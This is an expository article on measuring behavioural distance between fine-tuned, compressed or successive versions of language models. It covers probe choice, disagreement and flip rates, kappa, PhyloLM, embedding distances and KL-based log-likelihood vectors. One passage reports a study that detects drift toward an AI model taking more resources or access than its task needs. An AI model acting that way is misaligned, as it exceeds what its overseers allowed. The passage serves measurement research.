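# Measuring how far apart fine-tuned versions of a model are in behaviour, and how the choice of probes changes the answer

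## What a behavioural distance is and what it is used for

A behavioural distance is a number that measures how differently two language models respond to the same inputs. It is zero when their recorded responses agree on every input, and it grows as they diverge. Researchers mostly use it to compare closely related models, such as last month's and this month's versions of a chatbot, or several specialised versions of one original model.

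A language model is a function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Given any text, it assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next, and software writes an answer by drawing tokens one at a time from those probabilities. Training adjusts the weights on example text. Developers save the weights as training proceeds, and each saved version is called a checkpoint. Fine-tuning is a further, usually much shorter, round of training on narrower material, and the model it starts from is called the base model. One base model can have many fine-tuned versions. In *Statistical inference on black-box generative models in the data kernel perspective space*, for example, Helm, Acharyya and colleagues (2024) made fifty fine-tuned versions of Meta's LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, training each on 500 question-and-answer pairs from Yahoo! Answers.

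The effects of fine-tuning tend to spread beyond the topic of the training material. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) fine-tuned another Meta model, Llama-3 8B Instruct, on computer code, then compared it with its base on continuing Wikipedia passages, a task that has little to do with code. Their statistical test detected the change more than half the time after a single pass through the training data (42 weight updates). Finding out what fine-tuning did to a model therefore requires looking at more than the task it was fine-tuned for.

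### Behaviour as probabilities, and the probes that sample it

A model that samples its answers may answer the same question differently each time. Its behaviour on one input is a probability distribution over all the answers it could give, and its behaviour as a whole is the collection of those distributions, one for every possible input. This collection is too large to write down. Llama-3 has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so a 250-token answer to a single input can take roughly 10^1277 forms.

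To compare how models behave, people choose some inputs and look at how each model responds. A probe here is an input that every model under comparison receives. (Researchers also use the word for a small classifier that they train on a model's internal activations.) The probe set is the finite list of probes used, and the probe population is the larger body of inputs that the list represents. In the simulations by Gao and colleagues, the population was Wikipedia text in five languages and the probe set was 25 random strings of 100 characters. They drew ten such sets to check whether their results held up. A domain is a group of probes on one kind of task, such as code, or borderline requests that a model might either answer or refuse.

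The results go into a table with one row per model and one column per probe, and each entry records what that model did with that probe. Qiao, Ding and Fan (2026), in *Mapping and Measuring the Behavioral Evolution of Large Language Models*, filled a table of 32 models by 10,000 prompts with one response per entry, then turned each response into an embedding, a list of 4,096 numbers that represents its meaning. *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (2025) instead records the probability that each of 1,018 models assigned to each text in a fixed collection.

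The toy example below uses invented entries to show the arithmetic. For the four code probes, the entries record whether the model's program works, and for the borderline request, whether the model answers.

| | Code 1 | Code 2 | Code 3 | Code 4 | Borderline request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | works | works | fails | fails | refuses |
| Checkpoint A | fails | works | works | fails | refuses |
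| Checkpoint B | works | works | fails | fails | answers |

### The general formula and its four choices

Nearly every behavioural distance is a weighted sum over the columns of such a table:

$$d(A,B) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i \, \delta(A_i, B_i)$$

Here $A_i$ and $B_i$ are the entries of models A and B for probe $i$, $\delta$ is a formula for the difference between two entries, and $w_i$ is the probe's weight, or how much it counts in the total. These weights are unrelated to the weights inside a model. Some published distances differ slightly from this form. For example, Helm and colleagues add up the squared differences and take the square root of the total.

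In the invented table, the difference on a probe is 1 if two entries differ and 0 if they match. If all five probes count equally, each has a weight of 1/5. Checkpoint A differs from the base model on two probes, a distance of 0.4, and checkpoint B on one, a distance of 0.2, so A has moved further. If code and borderline requests instead count equally as domains, each of the four code probes has a weight of 1/8 and the one borderline request has a weight of 1/2. A's distance falls to 0.25 and B's rises to 0.5, so B is now further from the base model, although only the probe weights have changed.

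The example of one borderline request and four code probes is exaggerated, but real probe sets are also weighted unevenly, often without anyone having argued for the weights. Qiao and colleagues give equal weight to each of their 10,000 prompts, so the weight of each domain depends on how many prompts it has. The prompts come from 13 public benchmarks, most of which contributed about 876 each. The two code benchmarks contributed only 257 and 164, so code gets 4.2 per cent of the weight, while the two mathematics benchmarks get 17.5 per cent. If a model changed only in how it writes programs, the measured distance would be very small.

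The formula does not specify the probes, their weights, what goes into the table or the per-probe formula. What goes into the table is easy to overlook. *RADE* (2026), a framework for operating language-model systems safely, compares versions by whether the system answers each request, abstains, passes the case to a human or authorises an action. Two versions that both answer a medical question therefore have a distance of zero on that probe, even if one answer is correct and the other is dangerous. *RADE* acknowledges this gap and recommends scoring correctness separately.

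Checking whether two answers are identical works badly as a per-probe formula for long, randomly sampled answers, because even two copies of the same model will almost never produce the same fifty tokens. Gao and colleagues got much better results with a formula that counts the positions at which two answers have the same token.

### Why not compare weights, or benchmark scores?

A distance between two models' weights requires no probes, but it does not measure how differently the models behave. Swapping two units inside a network, together with all their connections, changes the weights but leaves every output the same. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (Kishino, Takase and colleagues, 2025) tracked both kinds of distance late in the training of the Pythia models, a family with public checkpoints. The squared distance between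 weights grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps, while the corresponding behavioural quantity grew roughly as the number of steps to the power 0.2, with some variation by model size. With those exponents, ten times as many steps multiply the first by ten and the second by about 1.6. The weights kept drifting long after the behaviour had more or less settled. Weights are also comparable only between models of the same design, and outsiders cannot see the weights of most commercial models.

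The weights alone don't determine the behaviour either. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model that can reason step by step before it answers, on medical advice, three quarters of which was subtly harmful. He then compared it with a version trained only on correct advice, using questions about whether the model would take more resources or access than its task needed. The two versions differed by 1.2 percentage points with reasoning switched on, which is within the noise, and by 30 points with it switched off. Each version's weights were the same in both tests, so a row of the table has to represent a set of weights together with the settings it runs under.

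Benchmark scores fail differently, because they can stay the same when a model's behaviour changes. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with known correct answers, and the score is the share that a model gets right. In the invented table, all three models score 50 per cent on code, yet A has broken one program and repaired another. A user who relied on the first program would be worse off despite the unchanged score. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports real cases from successive versions of Anthropic's Claude models: one wrote JavaScript where the task called for Python, another wrapped its output in structure that nobody had requested, and several added explanations where the output should have been only code. The checks were manual and small in scale, so they are weak evidence of how common such changes are, but changes of this kind can break the software around a model without affecting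 its overall score for correctness.

A small distance between two models is also not evidence that either is good, since they may make the same mistakes.

### Four uses

The first use is checking an update for unwanted change. Providers change models without renaming them, and a company that has built a product on one wants to know which requests now produce different outcomes. *RADE* proposes a simple measure, the probability that two consecutive versions produce different outcomes for the same request, which the company estimates on a standing set of test requests. A probability above zero may reflect an improvement, but it can help the company decide where to look, depending on how the requests are weighted. In a preliminary run over seven kinds of misaligned behaviour, Kaplan found clear shifts in two but no change in the overall score.

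A second use is tracing which model another was derived from, for instance when a developer suspects that a competitor has fine-tuned its model and sold the result as original work. Fine-tuned models tend to produce the same next token as their base more often than unrelated models do, and *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) uses that tendency to define a distance. The closer two models are, the stronger the evidence that they share an origin. *TokenPrint* (2026) uses 250 prompts in 13 domains for the same purpose, with both the prompts and the domains fixed before any similarities between models were computed. This is a sensible precaution, because probes chosen later could easily favour the result the researchers hoped for.

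Third, a behavioural distance can show how much compression has changed a model. Storing each weight with fewer bits, called quantization, makes a model cheaper to run but may change its behaviour. Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services that offered Llama models in the summer of 2024 and found that 11 of them gave answers with a different distribution from that of the weights Meta had released. Compression is one possible cause, but a watermark or a faulty setting would also trigger the test. Some of the 11 were further from the original than a different model would have been. Kishino and colleagues found a median shift of 0.44 bits per byte of text for 8-bit compression and 0.40 for fine-tuning, though the two figures come from different collections of models.

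The fourth use is tracking change during training. The same researchers measured the distance between Pythia checkpoints 1,000 steps apart. It was typically 0.05 to 0.1 bits per byte early in training, after the initial warm-up, and about 0.01 to 0.05 towards the end. They also used the measure to find two training runs that had gone wrong, which they excluded from the analysis.

### When two probe sets disagree

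Under the formula, the distance depends on the probe set as well as the two models, but all four uses treat it as a fact about the models alone. The fifty fine-tuned versions of LLaMA-2 show that the choice of probes can matter. Helm and colleagues trained 25 of them partly on questions about politics and government, and the other 25 on no such questions. With ten probes about politics, the two groups separated cleanly on a map of the distances. With ten probes on topics absent from all the models' training data, the groups overlapped, and it took about fifty such probes to tell them apart as well as the ten political ones had.

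Both sets of ten probes were reasonable choices. The first is plainly better for finding out which models had seen the political material, but the second may well be a more accurate guide to how differently the fifty versions behave for someone who will never ask about politics. Helm and colleagues expect that knowing in advance which source of probes to prefer requires some prior understanding of the models.

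Some disagreements between probe sets are only sampling error. If both sets come from the same population, the two distances will converge as the sets grow. Consistent with this, Kishino and colleagues found that different random selections of 10,000 texts from one large corpus gave nearly the same distances. They did not test texts from another kind of source. Qiao and colleagues tested the other choices more thoroughly, and their ranking of distances changed little when they tried three other embeddings and several changes of formula, but they used the same bank of prompts throughout. Adding more probes of the same kind cannot settle a disagreement between sets drawn from different populations. If two reasonable probe sets give different distances, or put the same checkpoints in a different order, is one of them wrong?

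Biologists used the same kind of table in the 1950s and 1960s, when the founders of numerical taxonomy set out to compute the overall similarity of living things. The rows were organisms and the columns were their observable features, or characters. The biologists also faced the same question, because choosing different characters could change the similarity.

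## Computing a distance from answers and sampled text

People who use a commercial model through a website or a paid interface usually see only the text it returns. Several behavioural distances can be computed from that text alone. They differ mainly in the formula they apply to each probe, and each misses some differences between models. The formulas are simplest for questions with short, fixed answers and more complex for open-ended text.

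### Disagreement rate and flips

The disagreement rate is the share of probes on which two models give different answers:

$$D(A,B) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[A_i \neq B_i]$$

This is the distance used in the invented table, with all probes counting equally. Each term in the sum is 1 for a difference and 0 for a match. Machine-learning researchers also call this distance churn, and it can be large between models of equal accuracy. Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues (2021), in *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*, trained the same image classifier five times on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories. The runs differed only in random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the pictures. Each classifier labelled about 91.7 per cent of the test pictures correctly, but two of them typically disagreed on 8.0 per cent of the pictures.

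If the questions have right answers, one can count only flips, which are answers that change from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Suppose, for example, that two versions of a model each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly, but 10 answers went from right to wrong and 10 from wrong to right. Their accuracy is the same, but the flip rate is 20 per cent. The flip rate is never smaller than the change in accuracy, because it adds the two kinds of flip together instead of letting them cancel out. The disagreement rate also counts changes from one wrong answer to another. Here both versions get the same 20 questions wrong, and if they give different wrong answers to 5 of those, the disagreement rate is 25 per cent.

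Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, proposed flips as a distance for compressed models, which are supposed to behave like the originals, not just score as well. They left out changes from one wrong answer to another for two reasons. When a model writes its answer freely, two wrong answers rarely match word for word, so counting these changes would inflate the distance. On multiple-choice questions, users may not care which wrong answer they get. The second reason is weaker, since one wrong answer can do more harm than another.

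The table gives some of their results on MMLU, a benchmark of four-option exam questions. Each row compares a chat model with an 8-bit or 4-bit version compressed with the same software library. Accuracy changes are in percentage points, and the other figures are percentages of all questions.

| Compressed model | Change in accuracy | Flips | Disagreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi 6B, 8-bit | 0.00 | 3.62 | 5.20 |
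| Llama 2 70B, 8-bit | −0.55 | 3.32 | 4.61 |
| Llama 2 70B, 4-bit | −0.78 | 5.65 | 8.08 |
| Llama 2 7B, 4-bit | −1.51 | 10.65 | 16.63 |

The mildest of the six compression schemes, which stores only the weights in 8 bits, flipped between 0.3 and 1.4 per cent of answers. The larger figures are therefore unlikely to come from the measuring procedure.

The third row implies that about 3.2 per cent of the questions went from right to wrong, 2.4 per cent from wrong to right, and 2.4 per cent from one wrong answer to another. The first two figures seem oddly close at first sight, because the model started with more right answers than wrong ones, and a wrong answer that changes can move to any of three other options, only one of which is correct.

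Dutta and colleagues explain the balance by the model's confidence in each answer. In the uncompressed Llama 2 70B, the gap in probability between the top two options averaged 0.76 on questions it got right and 0.43 on those it got wrong. A small disturbance is more likely to change an answer when that gap is small, and 4-bit compression changed 13.2 per cent of the wrong answers but only 5.0 per cent of the right ones. About half of the changed wrong answers became correct. A small random disturbance should therefore leave accuracy roughly stable, so stable accuracy is poor evidence that a model has not changed.

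Flips were more common when the model had to write out its reasoning. On GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, an 8-bit version of a Cohere model had the same accuracy as the original, 69.5 per cent, but 12.4 per cent of its answers flipped. The 4-bit version of the Llama 2 70B chat model scored 0.9 points higher than the original, and 18.3 per cent of its answers flipped. On trivia questions, only 4.7 per cent of its answers did.

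It is less certain that users would notice. The researchers also tested the models on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversations that GPT-4 scored out of ten. All six compressed versions of Llama 2 70B scored below the original, and among the larger models, more flips on MMLU tended to go with lower scores. Some compressed versions of the smaller models scored above their originals, which the researchers attributed to noise in GPT-4's scoring. But the largest gain was 0.35 points, and Llama 2 70B lost 0.37 points at 8 bits, so noise of that size would make some of the losses doubtful too. The researchers describe flips only as a warning that behaviour has changed.

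Counting flips also requires an answer key, so it can't be used on probes such as borderline requests, where people disagree about what the model should do. The disagreement rate can still be used on these probes if someone first sorts the responses into categories such as "answers" and "refuses".

### An upper limit and two kinds of correction

Accuracy limits how far two models can disagree. Suppose that each probe has exactly one correct answer. If two models answer a probe differently, they cannot both be correct, so at least one of them is wrong. For every probe, then,

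$$\mathbf{1}[A_i \neq B_i] \le \mathbf{1}[A_i \text{ is wrong}] + \mathbf{1}[B_i \text{ is wrong}]$$

Averaging both sides over the probes gives

$$D(A,B) \le e_A + e_B$$

where $e_A$ and $e_B$ are the two error rates. Bhojanapalli and colleagues state this bound and credit a similar result to Madani and colleagues in 2004. In the example of 100 questions, both error rates are 30 per cent, so the disagreement rate could be anything up to 60 per cent. It would reach 60 if no question defeated both versions. The image classifiers had error rates of about 8.3 per cent, which allows a disagreement rate of up to 16.7 per cent, and the observed 8.0 was just under half of that.

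Two very accurate models will have a low disagreement rate even if they make very different errors. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) surveys several formulas meant to correct for this. The simplest divides the disagreement rate by one model's error rate. For the invented versions with 25 per cent disagreement, that gives 0.25/0.30 = 0.83. If the two models' error rates differ, the result depends on which one is used as the denominator.

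A symmetric version measures where the disagreement rate lies between the lowest and highest values that the error rates allow:

$$D_{\text{norm}} = \frac{D - |e_A - e_B|}{\min(e_A + e_B,\, 1) - |e_A - e_B|}$$

For the same two versions, this is 0.25/0.60 = 0.42. A value of 0 means perfect agreement only if the error rates are equal, although Klabunde and colleagues describe 0 as perfect agreement without that condition. If model A misses 10 of 100 questions, and model B gives the same 10 wrong answers and misses 20 more, they disagree on 20 questions but the value is still 0.

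Another correction allows for agreement by chance. Cohen's kappa, which began as a way of comparing human raters, is

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{D}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_e$ is how often the models would agree if each gave its answers at random in its usual proportions. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance, so $1-\kappa$ can serve as a distance.

Suppose that two models each refuse 5 of 100 borderline requests, with no request refused by both (invented figures). They disagree on 10 requests, so they agree on 90 per cent. If each model refused 5 per cent of requests at random, the expected agreement would be slightly higher, at 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905. Kappa is therefore 1 − 0.10/0.095 = −0.05. The raw agreement rate doesn't show that the models have no refusals in common.

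Kappa depends on the mix of answers as well as on the models. Adding 900 harmless requests that both models answer would cut the disagreement rate to 1 per cent but leave kappa just below zero. Kappa is undefined if both models answer every request, because $1-p_e$ is then zero.

### Sampling one token many times

All of these formulas compare one answer from each model, which causes trouble when models draw their answers at random. Suppose that model A continues a piece of text with one token 60 per cent of the time and another 40 per cent of the time, and model B does the opposite. A draw from A and a draw from B will differ 52 per cent of the time, but two draws from A will differ 48 per cent of the time, so a single comparison carries almost no information about whether the models differ.

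Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024), in *PhyloLM*, solve this problem with a method from population genetics. Geneticists compare populations by how common each variant of a gene, or allele, is in each of them. *PhyloLM* treats a model as a population, a context (the text that the model must continue) as a gene, and each possible next token as an allele. The researchers sample a short continuation of each context many times, estimate how common each one is, and compute a distance that takes its name from the geneticist Masatoshi Nei:

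$$S(A,B) = \frac{\sum_{c}\sum_{t} P_A(t|c)\,P_B(t|c)}{\sqrt{\sum_{c}\sum_{t} P_A(t|c)^2 \;\sum_{c}\sum_{t} P_B(t|c)^2}}, \qquad D(A,B) = -\ln S(A,B)$$

Here $P_A(t|c)$ is the share of A's draws on context $c$ that produced token $t$. With a single context, the numerator is the chance that a draw from A matches a draw from B, and the sums under the root are the chances that two draws from the same model match. Dividing by the root removes the effect of variation between draws from the same model.

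In the example, the numerator is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48. Each sum under the root is 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, so the root is also 0.52. The similarity is 0.48/0.52 = 0.923 and the distance is 0.080. The distance is 0 for two models with identical probabilities and infinite for two models that never produce the same token.

With several contexts, the formula adds up the products over all of them before it divides and takes the logarithm. It therefore gives more weight to contexts on which the models are nearly certain, and little to those on which they spread their probability over many tokens, regardless of how relevant each context is to users. If we add a second context that both models always continue with the same token, the similarity becomes 1.48/1.52 = 0.974 and the distance 0.027, whereas the plain average of the two contexts' distances would be 0.040.

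The number of draws per context also affects the measured distance. With one draw per context, the similarity is the share of contexts on which the draws match, so even two sets of draws from the same model look far apart. Yax and colleagues tested several settings on five small OpenAI models and settled on 128 contexts with 32 draws each, or 4,096 short queries per model. They took the contexts from mathematical web pages and, separately, from computer code, cutting each text off after 20 to 100 characters. They compared the first four characters of each continuation instead of the first token, because different models divide text into tokens differently.

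They applied the method to 111 open models and 45 closed ones, and the distances largely grouped them by family. The most relevant test for fine-tuning used five descendants of Mistral 7B whose ancestry the developers had published. A standard tree-building algorithm reconstructed the true family tree from distances computed with the mathematical contexts, but with the code contexts it got the branches right and put the root in the wrong place. A regression on the distances also predicted benchmark scores for model families left out when fitting it, with an average correlation of 0.68 between predicted and true scores.

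The evidence from the closed models is less reliable. Most of them were available only through chat interfaces, which add hidden text to the prompt, so the models may not have been continuing the same context.

Comparing only the first four characters can also miss the difference between an answer and a refusal. If one model begins its reply to a request with "I can help" and another with "I can't help", the first four characters are identical, so the method would record no difference.

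Yax and colleagues call the selection of contexts "somehow arbitrary" and note that geneticists also work with selected genes. They looked for contexts that separate models moderately well. If every model continues a context in the same way, as with "May the force be with", it cannot separate them, and if no two models ever match, every distance is at its maximum. This selection is sensible for reconstructing a family tree, but it means that the size of the distances partly reflects the choice of contexts, and a user's own requests may not separate the models to the same degree.

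### Comparing the meaning of whole responses

Two responses can give the same advice in entirely different words. Embeddings account for this because they represent a text's meaning. Qiao and colleagues compared the embedded responses of their 32 models in three ways.

Their main distance is the average over prompts of the straight-line distance between the two models' embeddings:

$$D_{\text{mean}}(A,B) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert E_A[i] - E_B[i] \rVert$$

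Suppose there are two prompts and each embedding has only two numbers. The two models' responses to the first prompt lie at (1, 2) and (4, 6), which are 5 apart, and their responses to the second are identical, so the mean distance is 2.5. Two differences of 2.5 would give the same mean, so the mean doesn't show whether a model changed a little everywhere or a lot in one place. It also leaves out anything the embedding doesn't capture, including anything after the first 1,024 tokens of a response. Because each model answered each prompt only once, the distance includes some random variation between samples.

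GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.1 mini were the closest pair by this measure, at a distance of 6.8. GPT-2, a model from 2019, was at an average distance of 88.5 from the others. For 21 of the 32 models, the nearest neighbour came from the same family.

The second comparison keeps the list of 10,000 prompt-by-prompt distances for each pair of models and looks for the pattern that best captures how these lists vary. The method is principal component analysis. It gives every prompt a coefficient, and a pair's score is

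$$s_{AB} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i\,(x_i - \bar{x}_i)$$

where $x_i$ is the pair's distance on prompt $i$, $\bar{x}_i$ is the average distance over all pairs, and $u_i$ is the coefficient. The researchers then rescale the scores. Prompts on which all pairs differ by about the same amount have almost no influence.

The score leaves out any disagreement that does not follow the main pattern. For example, if two prompts had coefficients of 0.8 and 0.6, a pair of models that was 3 units above average on the first and 4 units below average on the second would score 0.8 × 3 − 0.6 × 4 = 0, the same as a pair that was average on both. The coefficients also depend on which models are in the study, so adding a model can change the score of a pair already in it.

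The third comparison, the Gromov–Wasserstein discrepancy, ignores which response belongs to which prompt. It starts from the dissimilarities among each model's own responses, then pairs up the two models' responses so that the two patterns fit as closely as possible:

$$D_{\text{GW}}(A,B) = \min_{\pi} \sum_{a,b,c,d} \left(C_A[a,b] - C_B[c,d]\right)^2 \pi_{ac}\,\pi_{bd}$$

$C_A[a,b]$ is the dissimilarity between A's responses to prompts $a$ and $b$, and $\pi_{ac}$ is the amount of A's response $a$ that the pairing assigns to B's response $c$. The distance is the mismatch that remains after pairing.

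Suppose two models, A and B, give identical responses to eight of ten prompts, but B answers prompt 9 with A's response to prompt 10, and prompt 10 with A's response to prompt 9. If those two responses are 5 apart, the mean distance is (5 + 5)/10 = 1, while the Gromov–Wasserstein discrepancy is 0. This would be a serious failing when checking an update, because a model that answers the wrong question has plainly changed. The discrepancy is better suited to checking whether two models produce a similar range of responses. It also takes a lot of computation, and the researchers used only 256 of the prompts.

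Rank correlation is 1 when two measures put all 496 pairs of models in the same order. The second comparison had a rank correlation of 0.92 with the mean distance, and the third had 0.77. In all three, models from different families grew more alike over time.

That trend may be partly due to the prompts. Most of them came from benchmarks with correct answers, and newer models get more of those answers right. As the bound on disagreement shows, models that are nearly always correct can disagree on only a few answers. The same models could be diverging in how they handle borderline requests or requests for advice, and these distances would barely reflect it.

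### Different formulas on the same prompts

Qiao and colleagues also ran a check that kept a separate embedding for each token instead of averaging them into one per response. They compared these sets of token embeddings prompt by prompt using maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of how far apart two samples are. The rank correlation with the mean distance was 0.98, and 28 of the 32 models kept the same nearest neighbour. This is good evidence that averaging the tokens did not distort the ranking. Like their other checks, it used the same prompts throughout, so it provides no evidence about other prompts.

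Dutta and colleagues found similar agreement on MMLU, where flips had a rank correlation of 0.98 with KL divergence, a distance computed from the models' probabilities. But they also found that the ranking of models by flips can depend on the benchmark. They compressed Yi 34B to 8 bits with one method and to 4 bits with another, called AWQ. On MMLU the 8-bit version was closer to the original, with 2.5 per cent flips against 4.5 for the 4-bit version. On PIQA, which tests everyday physical common sense, the order was reversed, with 5.0 per cent for the 8-bit version and 3.2 for the 4-bit one.

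The 4-bit version was also closer to the original on the other five benchmarks in that comparison. MMLU may differ for reasons other than its subject matter, because its prompts included five worked examples and the others included none. Either way, anyone who picked the version with fewer flips on MMLU would have picked the one further from the original on all six other benchmarks.

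## Computing a distance from probabilities

Researchers who have a model's weights can read its probabilities directly instead of estimating them from repeated samples. Probabilities also capture changes that a single answer would hide, such as a model becoming much less sure of an answer it still gives. The most common distance computed from probabilities is KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence.

### Two distances for a single token

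Suppose that a text can continue with only two tokens (all the two-token figures in this section are invented). Model A gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and model B gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The KL divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL}(A,B) = \sum_t P_A(t)\,\ln\frac{P_A(t)}{P_B(t)}$$

For each token $t$, the formula takes the logarithm of the ratio of A's probability to B's. It then averages these logarithms, weighting each token by how often A produces it. Here that gives 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.4) = 0.226. The result is in nats because the logarithms are natural. Base-2 logarithms would give bits, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

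Swapping the models gives 0.311 nats. The order matters because KL averages over the outputs of the first model. If A chooses evenly between two tokens and B always chooses the first, KL(A,B) is infinite, because half the time A produces a token that B never would, while KL(B,A) is 0.69 nats. When a fine-tuned checkpoint is compared with its base model, putting the base model first gives little weight to behaviour that only the checkpoint shows, such as new refusals.

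Total variation has no direction. It is half the sum of the absolute differences:

$$\mathrm{TV}(A,B) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_t \left|P_A(t) - P_B(t)\right|$$

It runs from 0, for identical probabilities, to 1, for models with no outputs in common. In the example it is 0.3.

In that example, the first token is still the most likely one in both models. If A's probabilities are instead 0.51 and 0.49, and B's are 0.49 and 0.51, the KL divergence is only 0.0008 nats and the total variation 0.02, but the most likely token changes. Which case matters more depends on how people use the model. Software that always takes the most likely token would behave differently only in the second case. Someone who samples tokens from the model's probabilities would be far more likely to notice the first, in which the less likely token goes from one draw in ten to four in ten.

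### From one token to many

The KL formula sums over every possible output, and a language model can produce far too many texts to compute that sum. One solution is to give both models the same text, compare their probabilities for the next token at every position, and average the results. Researchers call it teacher forcing when models read a given text instead of continuing from their own output.

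Even this simple procedure involves choices that affect the result. Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Is Not Direction*, worked with a model whose vocabulary has 248,320 tokens, so one full set of probabilities takes about 485 kilobytes. For some of their measurements they kept only the 60 most likely tokens, which take 480 bytes. If a token on the original model's list was missing from the other model's list, they gave it a log-probability of −10, since a probability of zero would have made the divergence infinite. In the same measurements they averaged over only the response and left out the user's prompt, because the model never has to write it.

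### Log-likelihood vectors

*Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* estimates KL from one number per model and text, instead of comparing full sets of probabilities. Each model therefore processes the texts only once, however many other models it is compared with. The texts are the probes, and the method has four steps.

1. Choose a fixed set of texts.
2. Score each text under each model. The score, called the log-likelihood, is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to each token in turn. A model's list of scores is its log-likelihood vector.
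3. Centre the scores by subtracting each model's average score from all of its scores. (The researchers also subtract each text's average over all the models, which makes the numbers easier to interpret but leaves the distances unchanged.)
4. For each pair of models, take the difference between their centred scores on each text, square it, average the squares over the texts and halve the result.

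The invented scores below show the arithmetic.

| | Text 1 | Text 2 | Text 3 | Text 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, score | −100 | −120 | −90 | −110 | −105 |
| Model B, score | −101 | −123 | −91 | −113 | −107 |
| Model A, centred | 5 | −15 | 15 | −5 | 0 |
| Model B, centred | 6 | −16 | 16 | −6 | 0 |

The centred scores differ by 1 on every text, so the average square is 1 and the estimated KL divergence is 0.5 nats per text. The average square is also the variance of the log-ratio $r(x) = \ln P_A(x) - \ln P_B(x)$, so the rule is

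$$2\,\mathrm{KL}(A,B) \approx \mathrm{Var}\left[\ln P_A(x) - \ln P_B(x)\right]$$

The variance of $r$ can stand in for its average, the KL divergence, because B's probabilities must add up to 1. The average of $e^{-r}$ over texts drawn from A is therefore exactly 1. When $r$ is small, $e^{-r}$ is close to $1 - r + r^2/2$, so the average of $r$ must be about half the average of $r^2$. The KL divergence is tiny compared with $r$, so its square is negligible, and the average of $r^2$ is almost the same as the variance.

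### When the variance formula fails

The derivation assumes the two models are similar. The pair with probabilities 0.51 and 0.49 meets that condition, and half the variance gives the correct 0.0008. For the pair with 0.9 and 0.6, the formula is inaccurate and its result depends heavily on which model the samples come from. Half the variance is 0.144 with samples from A and 0.385 with samples from B, while the true divergences are 0.226 and 0.311.

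The texts must also come from a source close to both models, meaning that the models give its texts roughly the probabilities with which they occur. *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models* proves that the source can be one of the models being compared, or a mixture of them, provided that all of them are close together. Because no particular source is required, the estimate stays valid if some models saw the texts during training.

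If the source of the texts is unsuitable, centring can hide a real difference. Suppose B's probability for every text in the set is the same fraction of A's. The centred scores are then identical and the distance is zero. But B's probabilities still add up to 1, so B must give more total probability than A to texts outside the set. Something close to this could happen if the set consists of web pages and fine-tuning changes how a chatbot answers people but hardly affects the relative probabilities it gives to those pages.

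For models that are far apart, the researchers recommend treating the vectors as a description of each model rather than reading the distances as accurate KL values.

### A map of 1,018 models

The researchers applied the method to 1,018 models, most of them among the most downloaded on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. The probes were 10,000 passages, averaging 972 bytes, from the Pile, a large public collection of training text. About 24 per cent came from web pages, 18 per cent from full biomedical papers, 12 per cent from the preprint server arXiv and 9 per cent from code on GitHub. The researchers raised the lowest 2 per cent of scores to a common minimum so that a few extremely improbable passages would not dominate the results. Scoring all the passages took about ten minutes for a model with seven billion weights.

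Related models were mostly close together. Nine of the ten nearest neighbours of Llama-3-8B have Llama 3 in their names. But at least on these texts, the base version of DeepSeek's 7-billion-weight model was nearer to the base version of a larger DeepSeek model than to its own chat version.

The evidence that the distances approximate KL is encouraging but indirect. For Llama-2-7B and its chat version, the researchers compared a token-by-token variant of the estimate with the KL divergence computed from the full probabilities, and found a correlation of 0.89 over the 10,000 passages. Computing the true divergence for every pair of 287 models was too hard, so they compared the main method with another variance-based estimate and found a correlation of 0.90. Both tests show that the estimates rise and fall together, but they don't establish that the estimates are the right size.

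### Typical distances in bits per byte

Longer texts tend to have larger divergences, so Kishino and colleagues divide the KL divergence by the average length of the passages and report it in bits per byte. Measuring per byte also helps when models divide text into tokens differently. A divergence of 0.1 means that a code designed for model B's probabilities would need an extra 0.1 bits to store each byte of text from model A.

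They used the same 10,000 passages to measure many kinds of change:

| Models compared | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, last 50,000 steps of training | 0.011 | 0.014 |
| Pythia checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, first 50,000 steps | 0.067 | 0.078 |
| Pythia-410M trained from different random starts | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Base model and fine-tuned version | 0.40 | 1.5 |
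| Original and 8-bit version | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| Original and 4-bit version | 0.49 | 0.91 |
| Two models of the same type, chosen at random | 0.95 | 2.8 |
| Any two models, chosen at random | 2.2 | 5.3 |

The mean distance for fine-tuning is almost four times the median, so a few of the 66 fine-tuned versions must have moved very far. The typical value is therefore a poor guide to how far a particular round of fine-tuning will move a model.

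Before computing the figures for training steps, Kishino and colleagues removed the 300 passages whose scores had jumped most between neighbouring checkpoints, so these figures leave out some large changes. The removal was reasonable, since the passage with the largest jump was a meaningless string of repeated symbols, but it means the rows for training steps do not use exactly the same probes as the other rows.

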